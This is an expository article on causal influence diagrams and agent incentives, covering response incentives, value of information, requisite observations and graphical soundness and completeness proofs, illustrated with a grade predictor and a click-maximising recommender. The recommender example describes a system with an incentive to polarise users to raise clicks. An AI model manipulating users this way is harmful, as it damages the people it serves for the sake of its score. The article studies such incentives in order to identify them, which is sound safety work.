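# Response incentives and instrumental control incentives in causal models of agents

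## Causal diagrams of an agent's decision

The causal study of incentives is a way to predict what an agent will do from the structure of its task. In this literature, an agent is anything that makes a decision to score as high as possible on some measure. It may be a person or a firm, but it is usually a machine learning system trained on an objective. The analyst ignores the agent's inner workings, assumes only that it is good at its task, and works out what doing the task well involves.

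A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal agent reacts to it. It has an *instrumental control incentive* if the agent's decision affects the agent's score through that variable, so the agent can gain by influencing it.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, introduced both terms in their present form and gave two examples of why a designer might care about them. In the first, a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades and is concerned about what the model responds to, because it wants accurate predictions that do not depend on race or gender. In the second, a content recommender picks posts to get clicks. Its designers want it to suit the user's interests without polarising the user to make their clicks more predictable, so they are concerned about what the system will act to change.

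The analysis of both worries has to start from a causal model, because correlations can't settle either one. Suppose polarised users click more often. Polarisation might make people click more, or heavy clickers might drift into polarising material. A recommender gains by polarising users only in the first case.

### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, each computed by a fixed function of its direct causes and its own noise term. Formally, it is a tuple $\langle \mathcal{E}, V, F, P\rangle$, where $V$ contains the variables of interest, $\mathcal{E}$ contains one noise term for each of them, $F$ contains one function for each, and $P$ is a probability distribution over the noise. No variable may cause itself, directly or indirectly. All randomness comes from the noise, so once every noise term has a value $\varepsilon$, the functions determine everything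 else. The noise terms must be independent of one another, so if two variables share a hidden common cause, the modeller has to add that cause as a variable.

The grade example makes a convenient first model. The numbers are invented, and every variable takes the value 0 or 1.

- Race $R$ is a fair coin.
- High school $H$ equals $R$ with probability 0.8 and is the opposite of $R$ otherwise.
- Education $Q$ equals $H$ with probability 0.9 and is the opposite of $H$ otherwise.
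- Grade $G$ equals $Q$.
- Gender is another fair coin, independent of all the rest.

The noise terms flip the value of high school with probability 1/5 and the value of education with probability 1/10.

An *intervention*, written $do(H=1)$, replaces the function for $H$ with the constant 1 and leaves every other function unchanged. This differs from learning that $H=1$. Among applicants who attended school 1, 80% have $R=1$, because race influences schooling. If someone assigns all applicants to school 1, the share with $R=1$ stays at 50%, because schooling does not influence race. The probability of a high grade is 0.9 in both cases.

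The *potential response* $G_{H=1}$ is the value that the grade would take under that intervention. The modeller changes the school and recomputes the grade while holding the noise fixed, which represents everything about the applicant that the model doesn't list. This lets the modeller say what would have happened to the same applicant, which is often what fairness questions are about.

Probabilities alone cannot support such statements. Take an applicant with $R=0$ and $H=0$. Under the flipping noise described above, she would certainly have attended the other school had her race been different, because the noise did not flip her school and it therefore follows her race. Suppose instead that 60% of applicants attend whichever school goes with their race, 20% attend school 0 regardless and 20% attend school 1 regardless. School still matches race 80% of the time, and every intervention on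 either variable has the same statistical effect as before. Yet the probability that this applicant would have changed schools is now 0.6/0.8, or 75%. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) makes the same point with a lawn and a sprinkler. This is why we need to write down functions and noise terms as well as conditional probabilities. The grade predictor model keeps the flipping noise.

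### The recommender, and effects that travel by one route

In the second example a recommender shows a user one post, $D$, either political or apolitical. The post can change the user's opinion, $O$, and post and opinion together determine the chance of a click, $U$. Every user starts calm. A political post makes the user polarised; an apolitical one does not. These are the click probabilities:

| | Calm user | Polarised user |
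|---|---|---|
| Political post | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Apolitical post | 0.5 | 0.3 |

To turn the table into a function, let the noise term for clicks be a whole number from 1 to 10, with each equally likely, and let the user click when that number is at most ten times the table's entry.

Only two of the four entries ordinarily occur. A political post polarises the user and gets a click with probability 0.8, while an apolitical post leaves the user calm and gets a click with probability 0.5. The other two entries matter for working out how much of the political post's success is due to its effect on the user's opinion.

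A *nested counterfactual* expresses that question exactly. Let $O_d$ be the opinion the user would hold after seeing post $d$. Then $U_{O_d}$ is the click that would result if the opinion took that value while the post itself stayed the same. In symbols, $U_{O_d}(\varepsilon) = U_o(\varepsilon)$ with $o = O_d(\varepsilon)$. If the recommender in fact shows a political post and $d$ is the apolitical one, the user reads the political post with the calm opinion that the apolitical post would have left in place, and clicks with probability 0.4. Here, swapping the posts affects the click only through the opinion. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives a more everyday example, in which a lecturer considering whether to put a lecture online asks how students would do on the test if the lecture stayed offline but attendance fell as though it were online.

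Some statisticians distrust quantities like these because they combine two incompatible worlds, one where the user saw the political post and one where the user saw the other, and no experiment can put the same user in both. Carey acknowledges the criticism. It has limited force in the recommender example, since an experimenter who found a way to keep users calm could show them political posts and measure the 0.4 directly. But equating that measurement with the nested counterfactual requires the noise terms to be independent, which no experiment can fully check.

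### Adding a decision and a score

A *causal influence diagram* adds an agent's decisions to the causal models described so far. It is a graph of causes and effects, without cycles, with three types of node: decisions, utilities (the quantities whose sum the agent tries to maximise) and ordinary variables, which the literature calls structure nodes. Utility nodes have no arrows leaving them. Drawings show decisions as rectangles and utilities as diamonds.

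An arrow into a decision marks the variable it comes from as an *observation*, meaning the agent can use its value when it decides. The grade predictor's diagram contains the chain race → high school → education → grade, plus arrows into the predicted grade from high school and gender. The predictor therefore observes the applicant's high school and gender, but not race, education or the grade itself. The utility, accuracy, has arrows from the grade and the predicted grade, and equals 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The recommender's diagram has three arrows: post → opinion, opinion → click and post → click. Its decision has no observations, since all users start out alike.

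A *structural causal influence model* is a causal influence diagram with every function and noise distribution specified except the function for the decision. The agent supplies this missing function by choosing a *policy* $\pi$, a rule that turns the observations, and possibly some private randomness, into a decision. Adding the policy gives an ordinary structural causal model, $M_\pi$, in which interventions, potential responses and nested counterfactuals have their usual meaning. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy gives a higher expected total utility in the model it completes.

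In the recommender, completing the model with the policy "always show a political post" gives an expected score of 0.8, while "always show an apolitical post" gives 0.5. The first policy is optimal, and randomly mixing the two lowers the score towards 0.5. The grade predictor has four possible situations (two schools times two genders) and two possible predictions in each, so it has sixteen deterministic policies. The only optimal policy is to predict that the grade equals the school, which is right 90% of the time, because in each situation the opposite prediction is right only 10% of the time.

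Leaving the decision's function unspecified lets an analyst add or remove an observation and work out how the best attainable score changes, without revising any other part of the model.

Everitt and colleagues point out that a model with one decision covers supervised learning, in which the decision is a prediction, and contextual bandits, in which a system picks one action after seeing some information. It also covers a longer task if the modeller treats the choice of a whole strategy as a single decision.

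### Reading independence off the diagram

The diagram shows a good deal even with no numbers filled in. The main tool for reading it is *d-separation*, a test on the graph that shows when two variables must be independent given the values of some others. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) explains that influence runs only forwards along an arrow, but information runs both ways. Rain makes the ground wet, for example, and wet ground is evidence of rain. To tell whether one variable carries information about another, we therefore have to examine every path between them, whichever way its arrows point. Three patterns can occur along a path.

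In a chain such as race ($R$) → high school → education ($Q$), the first variable gives information about the last only if the middle one is unobserved. If we know only an applicant's race, the probability that $Q=1$ is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for $R=1$ and 0.26 for $R=0$. If we also know that the applicant attended school 1, the probability is 0.9 for either value of $R$.

A fork has a common cause in the middle, as in predicted grade ← high school → education. Under the optimal policy, the prediction matches the applicant's education nine times in ten, though neither influences the other. Observing the middle variable closes this path too. Applicants from the same school all get the same prediction, so it carries no further information about how well any of them learned.

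Observing a collider opens a path instead of closing it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) borrows a standard example from Judea Pearl, in which a burglar and a small earthquake can each set off an alarm: burglar → alarm ← earthquake. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent, so the path is closed at first. Hearing the alarm opens it, and learning that there was no earthquake then makes a burglary much more likely. A phone call from the security company also opens the path, because the call is an effect of the alarm.

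A set of variables $Z$ blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle is in $Z$, or a collider with neither its middle nor any descendant of the middle in $Z$. A path that starts or ends in $Z$ also counts as blocked. If $Z$ blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given $Z$ in every model with that graph. If $Z$ leaves a path open, they are dependent given $Z$ in almost all such models.

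Once the high school and the predicted grade are known, gender carries no information about accuracy. Gender's only arrow goes into the predicted grade, so every path from gender to accuracy starts there. One path continues forwards to accuracy. The predicted grade is the middle of a chain on this path, so conditioning on it blocks the path. The other path turns back towards high school. Here the predicted grade is a collider, so conditioning on it opens the path at that point, but the path is blocked at high school, which is the middle of a fork and is also in the conditioning set. Gender is therefore useless to the predictor, whatever numbers the modeller puts in. High school has an open path to accuracy through education and grade, so the diagram gives no reason to ignore it. The same test underlies the rule for finding *material* observations, meaning those whose removal lowers the best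 attainable score.

### Sound and complete criteria

A *graphical criterion* is a rule for answering a question about a model from its graph alone. All the criteria for incentives either show that a given diagram cannot produce an incentive on a given variable or leave that possibility open.

A graphical criterion is *sound* if, whenever it rules out an incentive for a diagram, no model with that diagram has the incentive. A diagram *admits* an incentive if at least one model with that diagram has it. The criterion is *complete* if every diagram admits all the incentives that the criterion does not rule out for it.

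Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A rule that never excludes anything is sound, and one that always excludes is complete. The rule "two variables are independent if no path of any kind connects them" is sound but incomplete, because it does not cover the burglar and the earthquake, which are independent despite the path between them. D-separation identifies them as independent, and the theorem about open and blocked paths shows that d-separation is both sound and complete as a test of independence.

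When a complete criterion fails to exclude an incentive, this shows only that some choice of functions produces the incentive, and the system under study may have different ones. For example, if all four of the recommender's click probabilities are set to 0.5, the diagram can stay the same even though the user's opinion no longer affects the score. A finding that a diagram excludes an incentive is therefore stronger than a finding that it admits one, which is a reason to examine the system's actual functions.

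### Why every arrow must be causal

Two causal diagrams can match on every probability and still imply different incentives. Everitt and colleagues devote an appendix of their 2021 paper to this, and simple functions illustrate it.

Suppose a variable $X$ copies a decision $D$, and the score $U$ copies $X$, so the true diagram is $D \to X \to U$. In an alternative diagram, $X$ and $U$ each copy $D$ directly, and no arrow joins $X$ to $U$. Whatever policy the agent follows, all three variables are equal in both diagrams, so nobody could distinguish the diagrams from a record of the agent's behaviour. But the agent earns its score through $X$ in the first diagram and not in the second. Holding $X$ at 0 would reduce the score to 0 in the first and leave it unchanged in the second. An analyst using the second diagram would therefore wrongly report that there is no instrumental control incentive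 on $X$.

The same problem affects response incentives. Let $Y$ be a fair coin and let $X$ copy it. The agent observes $X$ and scores 1 for matching it. Flipping $Y$ flips $X$, which flips the decision of any optimal agent. If the arrow is reversed, so that $X$ is the coin and $Y$ the copy, the probabilities stay the same, but flipping $Y$ no longer affects the decision. In the grade predictor, the corresponding mistake would be to draw high school → race. The diagram would still give the correct 80% match, but the analysis would miss the predictor's response to race.

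This could easily happen with the recommender. Political posts always polarise and apolitical ones never do, so its logs cover only two of the table's four cells. A modeller with only those logs could delete the arrow from opinion to click, record click rates of 0.8 and 0.5 for the two kinds of post, and fit the data perfectly. The click rates in the other two cells, 0.4 and 0.3, have to come from another source, such as an experiment or prior knowledge of how people behave.

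Everitt and colleagues accept that this need for causal knowledge is a weakness of the method. Their partial answer is that many causal relationships follow from the design of the agent and its objective. This is true for some arrows. For example, the builder of a recommender knows that its score counts clicks. But the builder can't learn from the design whether posts change opinions or whether race affects schooling, because those are facts about people.

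### Origins of the framework

Influence diagrams began as an aid to human decision-makers. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* dates their invention to the mid-1970s, but *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* reports a first use in 1973, in a study of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and of the value of the information the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. The region had too many possible scenarios for a conventional decision tree. In *Influence Diagrams*, Howard and Matheson (2005) describe the diagram as something computers can process and people in all walks of life can understand.

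These early diagrams were not fully causal. Later work by David Heckerman and Ross Shachter gave them causal meaning downstream of the decision. This is enough to work out the consequences of a choice, but not to ask how a decision responds to race, which lies upstream. Pearl's structural causal models covered the whole graph but had no decisions or utilities. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid described a hybrid, the "functional influence diagram", which Everitt and colleagues credit as the origin of their model. However, Dawid (2014) calls an approach without potential responses or deterministic functions more straightforward, both philosophically and mathematically.

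The first of the incentive papers, a 2019 preprint by Everitt and colleagues, used conditional probabilities instead of structural functions. Its two incentives concerned what an agent would gain from observing a variable or from being able to set it. A few months later, Carey and colleagues objected that these definitions included things the agent cannot do. Under them, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, and a pilot would have an incentive to observe the altitude even if the sensors were broken beyond repair. Carey and colleagues' 2020 preprint defined response incentives and what it called control incentives to capture only what an agent can react to or affect. Those definitions compare what happens with what would have happened under the same noise, so they required a return to structural functions.

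The 2021 paper, presented at the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, merged the two preprints and gave the control incentive its present name. Carey's doctoral thesis at Oxford contains an extended version. It applies the definitions to sets of variables, compares them with accounts of intention, and adds a third concept, the impact incentive, for variables that an optimal agent affects whether or not doing so helps its score.

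## Which observations an optimal decision needs

The grade predictor observes each applicant's high school and gender, but its only optimal policy ignores gender. An analyst can measure how much an agent needs an observation by deleting the arrow from that observation to the decision and comparing the best score the agent can achieve with and without that arrow.

### Materiality and value of information

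Let $\mathcal{V}^*(M)$ be the highest expected utility that any policy attains in a model $M$, and let $M_{X \not\to D}$ be the same model without the arrow from the observation $X$ to the decision $D$. The observation is *material* if

$$\mathcal{V}^*(M_{X \not\to D}) < \mathcal{V}^*(M).$$

With both high school and gender as inputs, the predictor's best accuracy is 0.9. Without high school, its only input is gender, which is unrelated to grades, so its best accuracy falls to 0.5. High school is therefore material. Removing only gender leaves the best accuracy at 0.9, so gender is immaterial.

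As Carey explains, an observation is material exactly when every optimal policy uses it. Some optimal policies may still use an immaterial observation. Suppose applicants enter their high school twice on the application form, and the predictor receives the two answers instead of the school itself. If applicants always answer correctly, an optimal policy can rely on either answer, so neither is material. Yet deleting both lowers accuracy by 0.4. Testing a system by removing one input at a time could miss this effect.

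*Value of information*, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1966, extends the comparison to variables that the agent does not yet observe. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, define it as the difference between the best score with the arrow $X \to D$ and the best score without it:

$$\mathcal{V}^*(M_{X \to D}) - \mathcal{V}^*(M_{X \not\to D}).$$

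The value of observing a variable before deciding is never negative, because the agent can ignore what it sees. The variable must not lie downstream of the decision, since adding an arrow from it to the decision would then create a cycle. For example, a predictor cannot observe its own accuracy before making a prediction.

The value of a variable depends on what else the agent observes:

| What the predictor observes | Best accuracy |
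|---|---|
| Gender | 0.5 |
| Gender and race | 0.74 |
| Gender and high school | 0.9 |
| Gender, high school and race | 0.9 |
| Gender, high school and education | 1 |
| Gender and education | 1 |

High school is worth 0.4 to a predictor that observes only gender. Adding education is worth another 0.1, because the grade equals education and the predictor no longer has to infer education from the school. If the predictor observes education first, education is worth 0.5 and high school adds nothing. Race is worth 0.24 to a predictor that doesn't observe high school, but nothing to one that does. A designer worried about fairness can use these figures to see what a predictor would use if it could observe race.

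### Requisite observations

Those figures required a full model. The graph alone can sometimes show that an observation is worthless. Let $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ be the set of observations and $\mathbf{U}^D$ the set of utilities downstream of the decision. An observation $X$ is *non-requisite* if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from those utilities:

$$X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}.$$

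Otherwise it is *requisite*.

The condition covers only downstream utilities because the agent cannot affect any others. If the university also gained a point for each applicant from school 1, the high school would predict that point perfectly, but the predicted grade could not change it. The conditioning set includes the other observations because the test concerns what $X$ adds to them. It also includes the decision, which blocks the path $X \to D \to U$ that carries the agent's own reaction to $X$. Otherwise, every observation available at a decision that affects utility would count as requisite.

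Gender is non-requisite, because the high school and the predicted grade d-separate it from accuracy. To test race, we first add an arrow from race to the predicted grade. The path race → high school → education → grade → accuracy is blocked at the high school, which the predictor observes. Any path through the new arrow either continues forwards from the predicted grade, where it is blocked because we condition on that node, or goes back to another observation and stops there. Knowing race therefore can't improve the accuracy of a predictor that knows the high school, whatever the model's parameters. Education passes the test, because the path education → grade → accuracy contains nothing that the predictor observes.

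Everitt and colleagues note that materiality and value of information require only that the diagram have the right independences, not that every arrow be causal. For example, reversing the arrow between race and high school would leave every figure in the table unchanged.

An agent loses nothing by ignoring a non-requisite observation. For example, if an optimal policy reacts to gender, we can replace it with one that treats every applicant as though their gender were 0. Once the high school and the prediction are fixed, the chance of a correct prediction does not depend on gender. The best prediction for applicants of gender 0 is therefore equally good for those of gender 1, so the new policy scores as well as the old one.

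Observations can be dispensable one at a time but not together, as the two identical answers on the application form show, so ignoring several non-requisite observations at once needs a further argument. Everitt and colleagues use a property of d-separation. If $Y$ and $Z$ together separate $W$ from $X$, and $X$ and $Z$ together separate $W$ from $Y$, then $Z$ alone separates $W$ from both $X$ and $Y$. Independence in a particular probability distribution need not have this property, and the property fails for the two answers. The graphical test keeps both answers because the graph does not show that they are identical, and each has an open path to the grade through the unobserved high school.

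The *minimal reduction* of a diagram is what remains after deleting the arrows from all non-requisite observations to the decision. In the grade predictor, this removes only the arrow from gender. Some optimal policy always uses only the remaining observations, so the search for one can skip policies that depend on the others. This leaves four of the grade predictor's sixteen deterministic policies to search. Each additional yes-or-no observation squares the number of deterministic policies, so deleting several arrows shrinks the search far more than deleting one.

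### Why dependence is not enough

Everitt and colleagues proved that the test is complete for diagrams with one decision $D$. For a variable $X$ that is not downstream of $D$, a diagram admits positive value of information if and only if $X$ is requisite when the arrow $X \to D$ is present.

This does not follow from the completeness of d-separation alone, which guarantees only that if $X$ has an open path to utility, some model with that graph makes the two dependent. An observation can carry information about utility without helping the agent choose.

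Suppose that 90% of applicants from school 1 and 70% of those from school 0 get high grades, and that each school supplies half the applicants. The best policy is to predict a high grade for everyone. Its accuracy is 0.9 for school 1 and 0.7 for school 0, so the high school carries information about accuracy. But average accuracy is 0.8 whether or not the predictor observes the school, so the value of the information is zero. In other models, an observation might affect only the spread of the scores and not their average, which would not help an agent that maximises expected utility either.

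Small changes to the two percentages do not alter this result, because the best prediction is the same for both schools as long as both percentages stay above 50%. Carey leaves open how often an incentive is present when the diagram admits it, and suggests adapting the argument that variables joined by an open path are almost always dependent. The school example rules out an equally strong result for materiality, because the observation is requisite but has no value across a whole range of models.

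### Building a model in which the observation matters

To prove completeness, one must find functions that make the best decision depend on the observation. Van Merwijk and colleagues give the simplest case, a diagram in which $X$ and $D$ both point to $U$ and the agent observes $X$. Suppose $X$ is a fair coin and the agent scores 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 if it sees the coin and averages 0.5 if it does not, so the observation is worth 0.5.

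The general proof also has to cover observations connected to utility only through colliders. Let $A$ and $B$ be independent fair coins with values $-1$ and $1$. The agent observes $X$, which copies $A$, and $O$, which equals $A \cdot B$ and so reveals only whether the coins match. Its score is $B \cdot D$, so it gains 1 by choosing the value of $B$ and loses 1 by choosing the opposite. The path from $X$ to the score is

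$$X \leftarrow A \to O \leftarrow B \to U,$$

and observing the collider $O$ opens it.

Neither observation alone gives any information about $B$. If $O = -1$, the coins differ, but either could be the positive one. If the agent also sees $X = 1$, it knows that $B = -1$. In general, the agent can recover $B$ by multiplying the two observations, since $X \cdot O = A \cdot A \cdot B = B$, and so score 1 every time. Without $X$, every policy has an expected score of 0.

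A longer path needs more coins. Everitt and colleagues place independent coins $S^0, S^1, \ldots, S^m$ at the points where the path's arrows diverge. The observation $X$ reports $S^0$, and each collider sends the agent the product of the coins on either side of it, as an observation $O^i = S^{i-1} \cdot S^i$. The score is $S^m \cdot D$. The optimal decision is

$$D = X \cdot O^1 \cdot O^2 \cdots O^m = S^m,$$

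because every coin except the last appears twice in the product and cancels. If the agent loses $X$, the remaining observations fit both values of $S^m$ equally well.

If the observation $X$ is requisite, the diagram contains the paths this construction needs. A directed path runs from the decision to a utility, so the decision can affect the score. Another path connects $X$ to the same utility and is open given the decision and the other observations, so each collider on it leads to something the agent observes. Variables between the named points copy the values they receive, and variables off these paths are constant.

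In some diagrams, the routes from two colliders to their observations meet. The proof then replaces the stretch between the colliders with a path through the meeting point. Each replacement leaves fewer colliders, so after finitely many steps no such crossings remain. Completeness requires only one suitable model, even if that model looks nothing like the system that the diagram describes.

### The 1999 attempt and later proofs

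Fagiuoli and Zaffalon gave a sound version of the test in 1998, and Lauritzen and Nilsson gave another in 2001. In *Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (1999), Nielsen and Jensen tried to prove a complete criterion, partly so that computers would not have to process irrelevant variables. They called a variable "required" if some choice of functions makes the optimal strategy depend on it. This is the right property to aim for, but Everitt and colleagues found two faults in Nielsen and Jensen's treatment.

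Nielsen and Jensen tested whether an observation is connected to utility given everything the agent knows at the time of the decision, including the observation itself. Taken literally, this blocks every path from the observation at its starting point, so high school would fail the test in the grade predictor even though it is worth 0.4. Leaving the observation out of the conditioning set fixes this.

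The other fault is a gap in the proof. Nielsen and Jensen argued that an observation is required if the probabilities of the variables that determine utility vary with it. The schools with 90% and 70% high grades satisfy that condition, but the best prediction is the same for both. Some of Nielsen and Jensen's worked examples contain functions that change the best decision, including one in which several variables must match to reveal a hidden state. But they said that this half of their theorem was "apparent from the examples" and gave no general construction.

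Everitt and colleagues posted their result as a preprint in 2019 and credit two later papers with discovering it independently, though both papers address somewhat different questions. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2020), study when a learner can match an expert's performance despite seeing less than the expert did. In their example, a drone records the positions and speeds of cars on a highway but not the tail lights, which human drivers use to decide when to accelerate. They choose functions under which the expert always scores 1, while a learner that copies the recorded behaviour averages 0.5. With those functions, no policy based on the drone's data does better than 0.5, because the tail light works like the key in the coin example. Their theorem gives an exact graphical condition for when imitation is possible, but does not mention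 value of information.

Lee and Bareinboim, in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* (2020), let the agent choose both which variables to control and which to observe. Their first theorem identifies redundant observations with essentially the same d-separation condition. Their definition of redundancy keeps the rest of the agent's behaviour fixed when an observation is removed, whereas the definition of materiality allows the agent to choose a new optimal policy. They treat redundancy under optimal behaviour separately and give only a sufficient condition for it. They cite the earlier preprints on single decisions, so their main advance is handling several actions at once. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats choosing what to control and observe as a separate learning task.

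Van Merwijk and colleagues have since extended the completeness result to many diagrams with several decisions.

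## Response incentives

A grade predictor that already observes an applicant's high school gains nothing from also observing her race. But if her race had been different, she would have attended a different school, and the predictor would have predicted a different grade. Value of information misses this effect because it measures only what an agent would gain from observing a variable. Everitt and colleagues therefore start from another property of material observations, that they influence optimal decisions, and extend it to variables the agent may never observe.

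### The definition

Let $M$ be a structural causal influence model with one decision $D$, and let $X$ be an ordinary variable in it. A policy *responds* to $X$ if, once the policy completes the model, some intervention $do(X=x)$ changes the decision under some setting $\varepsilon$ of the noise. The variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it:

$$\forall \pi^* \;\; \exists x, \varepsilon : \quad D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon) \;\text{ in } M_{\pi^*},$$

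where $\pi^*$ ranges over the optimal policies.

The policy comes first in this formula, so different policies may respond to different interventions. Suppose a driver can take any of three roads to work. Roadworks close one of them at random each day, and she learns which before she leaves. She scores 1 for taking an open road and 0 otherwise, so the optimal policies are those that always avoid the closed road. If the roadworks move from the first road to the second, she can take the third road in both cases and not react. Any other single move also leaves one road open throughout, so no single move changes the decision under every optimal policy. But no road is always open, so every optimal policy reacts to some move, and the location of the roadworks has a response incentive. If the quantifiers were reversed, one intervention would have to change every optimal policy's decision, and the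 location would have no response incentive.

Both decisions in the formula use the same noise, including the policy's private randomness, so the formula compares decisions for a single applicant rather than averages across applicants. For example, suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin for each applicant and reverses the result for men. It predicts high grades for half the men and half the women, yet each applicant would have received the opposite prediction had their gender been different. The policy therefore responds to gender, but counting its predictions for each group would not reveal this.

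In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt and colleagues specify that interventions happen after the agent has fixed its policy, so the agent cannot revise the policy to allow for them. In their example, Mr Jones decides whether to water his lawn after reading the weather forecast. If someone secretly changes the forecast from sun to rain, he doesn't water the lawn. If he had known in advance that the forecast would be false, he would have ignored it. The definition concerns the first case, in which his policy is already fixed when the forecast is changed.

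### The criterion and the grade predictor

A diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to the decision. In other words, $X$ must be a requisite observation or an ancestor of one.

Carey and colleagues split the criterion into three conditions. There must be a directed path from $X$ to some observation $W$, a directed path from the decision to some utility, and an open path between $W$ and that utility given the decision and the other observations. The last two conditions together make $W$ requisite.

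They explain the idea with the lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. She knows how many graduate students are in the class, and this number affects attendance, so she has the means and a reason to respond to it. She also knows the reviews of her latest paper, but they have no bearing on the lecture. Student illness does, but she can't know in advance who will be ill. Of the three, only the number of graduate students can have a response incentive.

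In the grade predictor, the four variables below cover every combination of the two properties. The value of information figures are for a predictor that observes high school and gender.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive |
|---|---|---|
| High school | Yes (0.4) | Yes |
| Race | No | Yes |
| Education | Yes (0.1) | No |
| Gender | No | No |

High school is useful because it is the predictor's only evidence about education. Its arrow to the predicted grade remains in the minimal reduction and is the directed path the criterion requires. The only optimal policy predicts a grade equal to the value of the high school variable, so changing the school changes the prediction.

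Race provides no useful information beyond what the high school provides, but it has a response incentive because the path race → high school → predicted grade remains. An applicant's race can change the predictor's output as long as the predictor uses something that race influences, even if it has neither her race as an input nor an internal estimate of it.

Education would be useful to observe, but there is no directed path from it to the prediction. It affects only the grade and, through the grade, the accuracy. If a tutor raised an applicant from school 0 to the higher level of education, the predictor would still predict a low grade for her, and the prediction would be wrong.

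Gender has an arrow into the predicted grade, so a policy could respond to it. But the arrow is non-requisite and the minimal reduction removes it, so an optimal predictor does not need to respond to gender.

The "no" entries follow from the diagram alone, while the "yes" entries also depend on the functions. In the earlier variant where the best policy is to predict a high grade for everyone, neither high school nor race has a response incentive, even though the diagram allows one for each.

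An older term, *responsiveness*, describes influence in the opposite direction. Heckerman and Shachter call a variable responsive to a decision if the decision affects it. Accuracy is responsive to the predicted grade, while race and high school are not. No variable can both be responsive to a decision and have a response incentive for it, because it would have to be both downstream and upstream of the decision, and the diagram has no cycles. The terms are easy to confuse, especially because Carey uses "responsiveness" in a chapter title for the agent's responses to its environment.

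### Why a missing path rules the incentive out

Suppose the minimal reduction contains no directed path from $X$ to the decision. Some optimal policy uses only requisite observations, by the earlier argument for the minimal reduction. Since $X$ is neither a requisite observation nor upstream of one, intervening on $X$ does not change that policy's inputs. The policy's private randomness also stays the same, because the comparison holds the noise fixed. The policy therefore makes the same decision.

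So at least one optimal policy does not respond to $X$. This rules out a response incentive, which requires every optimal policy to respond.

Carey and colleagues gave a slightly different proof in their 2020 preprint. They start from any optimal policy and replace only the observations downstream of $X$ with fixed values. If the criterion fails for $X$, the resulting policy is still optimal. Their version shows that an agent can stop responding to a variable while still using observations that the variable doesn't influence.

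### Why a path makes the incentive possible

For the other half of the proof, we need a model in which every optimal policy responds to $X$, given only that the minimal reduction contains a path from $X$ to the decision. The smallest interesting case has the arrows

$$X \to W \leftarrow S \to U, \qquad W \to D \to U.$$

Let $S$ be a fair coin with values $-1$ and $1$, and let $X$ always equal 1. The agent observes $W = X \cdot S$, chooses $D$ from $-1$, 0 and 1, and scores $S \cdot D$. Since $X$ is 1, $W$ equals $S$, so the agent's best policy is to choose $D = W$, which scores 1 every time.

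Setting $X$ to 0 makes the observation 0 whichever way the coin lands. The agent never sees a 0 in normal operation, so optimality places no restriction on what it does then. But whatever it does, its decision can no longer depend on the coin, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[S \cdot D_{X=0}] = \mathbb{E}[S]\,\mathbb{E}[D_{X=0}] = 0.$$

Without the intervention, $\mathbb{E}[S \cdot D] = 1$. If $D_{X=0}$ and $D$ were equal under every setting of the noise, these two expectations would be equal. For every optimal policy, the decision must therefore change under some setting of the noise.

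Here $X$ lets the information about the coin through when it is 1 and blocks it when it is 0. Since $X$ is constant, the agent would learn nothing by observing it. $X$ has a response incentive but no value of information, just like race in the grade predictor.

The general proof attaches this valve to the chain of coins $S^0, \ldots, S^m$ from the materiality proof. The observation $W$ now equals $X \cdot S^0$ instead of $S^0$. When $X=1$, the optimal decision is still the product of all the observations, which equals $S^m$. When $X=0$, the product is 0, and the remaining observations are equally likely under either value of $S^m$. The calculation above then applies with $S^m$ in place of $S$.

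In a larger diagram, $X$ may be several arrows away from $W$. The variables on the path from $X$ copy its value until that path meets the path from $S^0$. The variable where the paths meet multiplies the two values, and later variables pass the product on to $W$.

Some of these named points may be the same variable, and the functions then need small adjustments. For example, if $X$ is both the observation and the first coin, it is random, and the construction reduces to the one for materiality. Setting $X$ to 0 then overwrites the coin too, but the proof still compares the new decision with the coin's original value, because the original decision matched that value.

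Paths that cross can also cause a problem, because one variable might have to carry two different values. The materiality proof reroutes such paths. Carey and colleagues instead let each ordinary variable hold a list of $m+4$ numbers, with separate positions for separate paths, so the values can pass through the same variable without interfering.

### Observations that duplicate or unlock one another

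In the earlier example, the predictor receives two identical answers about an applicant's high school but does not observe the school itself. One optimal policy uses only the first answer, and another uses only the second. For each answer, some optimal policy therefore does not respond to an intervention on it, so neither answer has a response incentive.

The school has a response incentive because changing it changes both answers, and every optimal policy must predict a low grade when both answers are 0 and a high grade when both are 1. Race has a response incentive for the same reason. An analyst who looked only at the predictor's inputs, one at a time, would find no response incentives and could conclude that optimal predictors need not react to anything.

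Every optimal policy responds to at least one of the answers. This follows from what the policy would predict if the first answer were 1 and the second 0, a combination that never occurs naturally. If it would predict a high grade, then changing the first answer of an applicant from school 0 changes the prediction for her. If it would predict a low grade, then changing the second answer of an applicant from school 1 changes the prediction for her. But different optimal policies respond to different answers, and the definition of a response incentive requires every optimal policy to respond to the same variable.

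Carey's thesis defines response incentives for sets of variables, which gives the natural result here. A policy responds to a set if, under some setting of the noise, changing the set's members together changes the decision. The set of both answers has a response incentive, although neither answer has one alone. The graphical criterion for a set is that the minimal reduction contains a directed path from at least one member to the decision.

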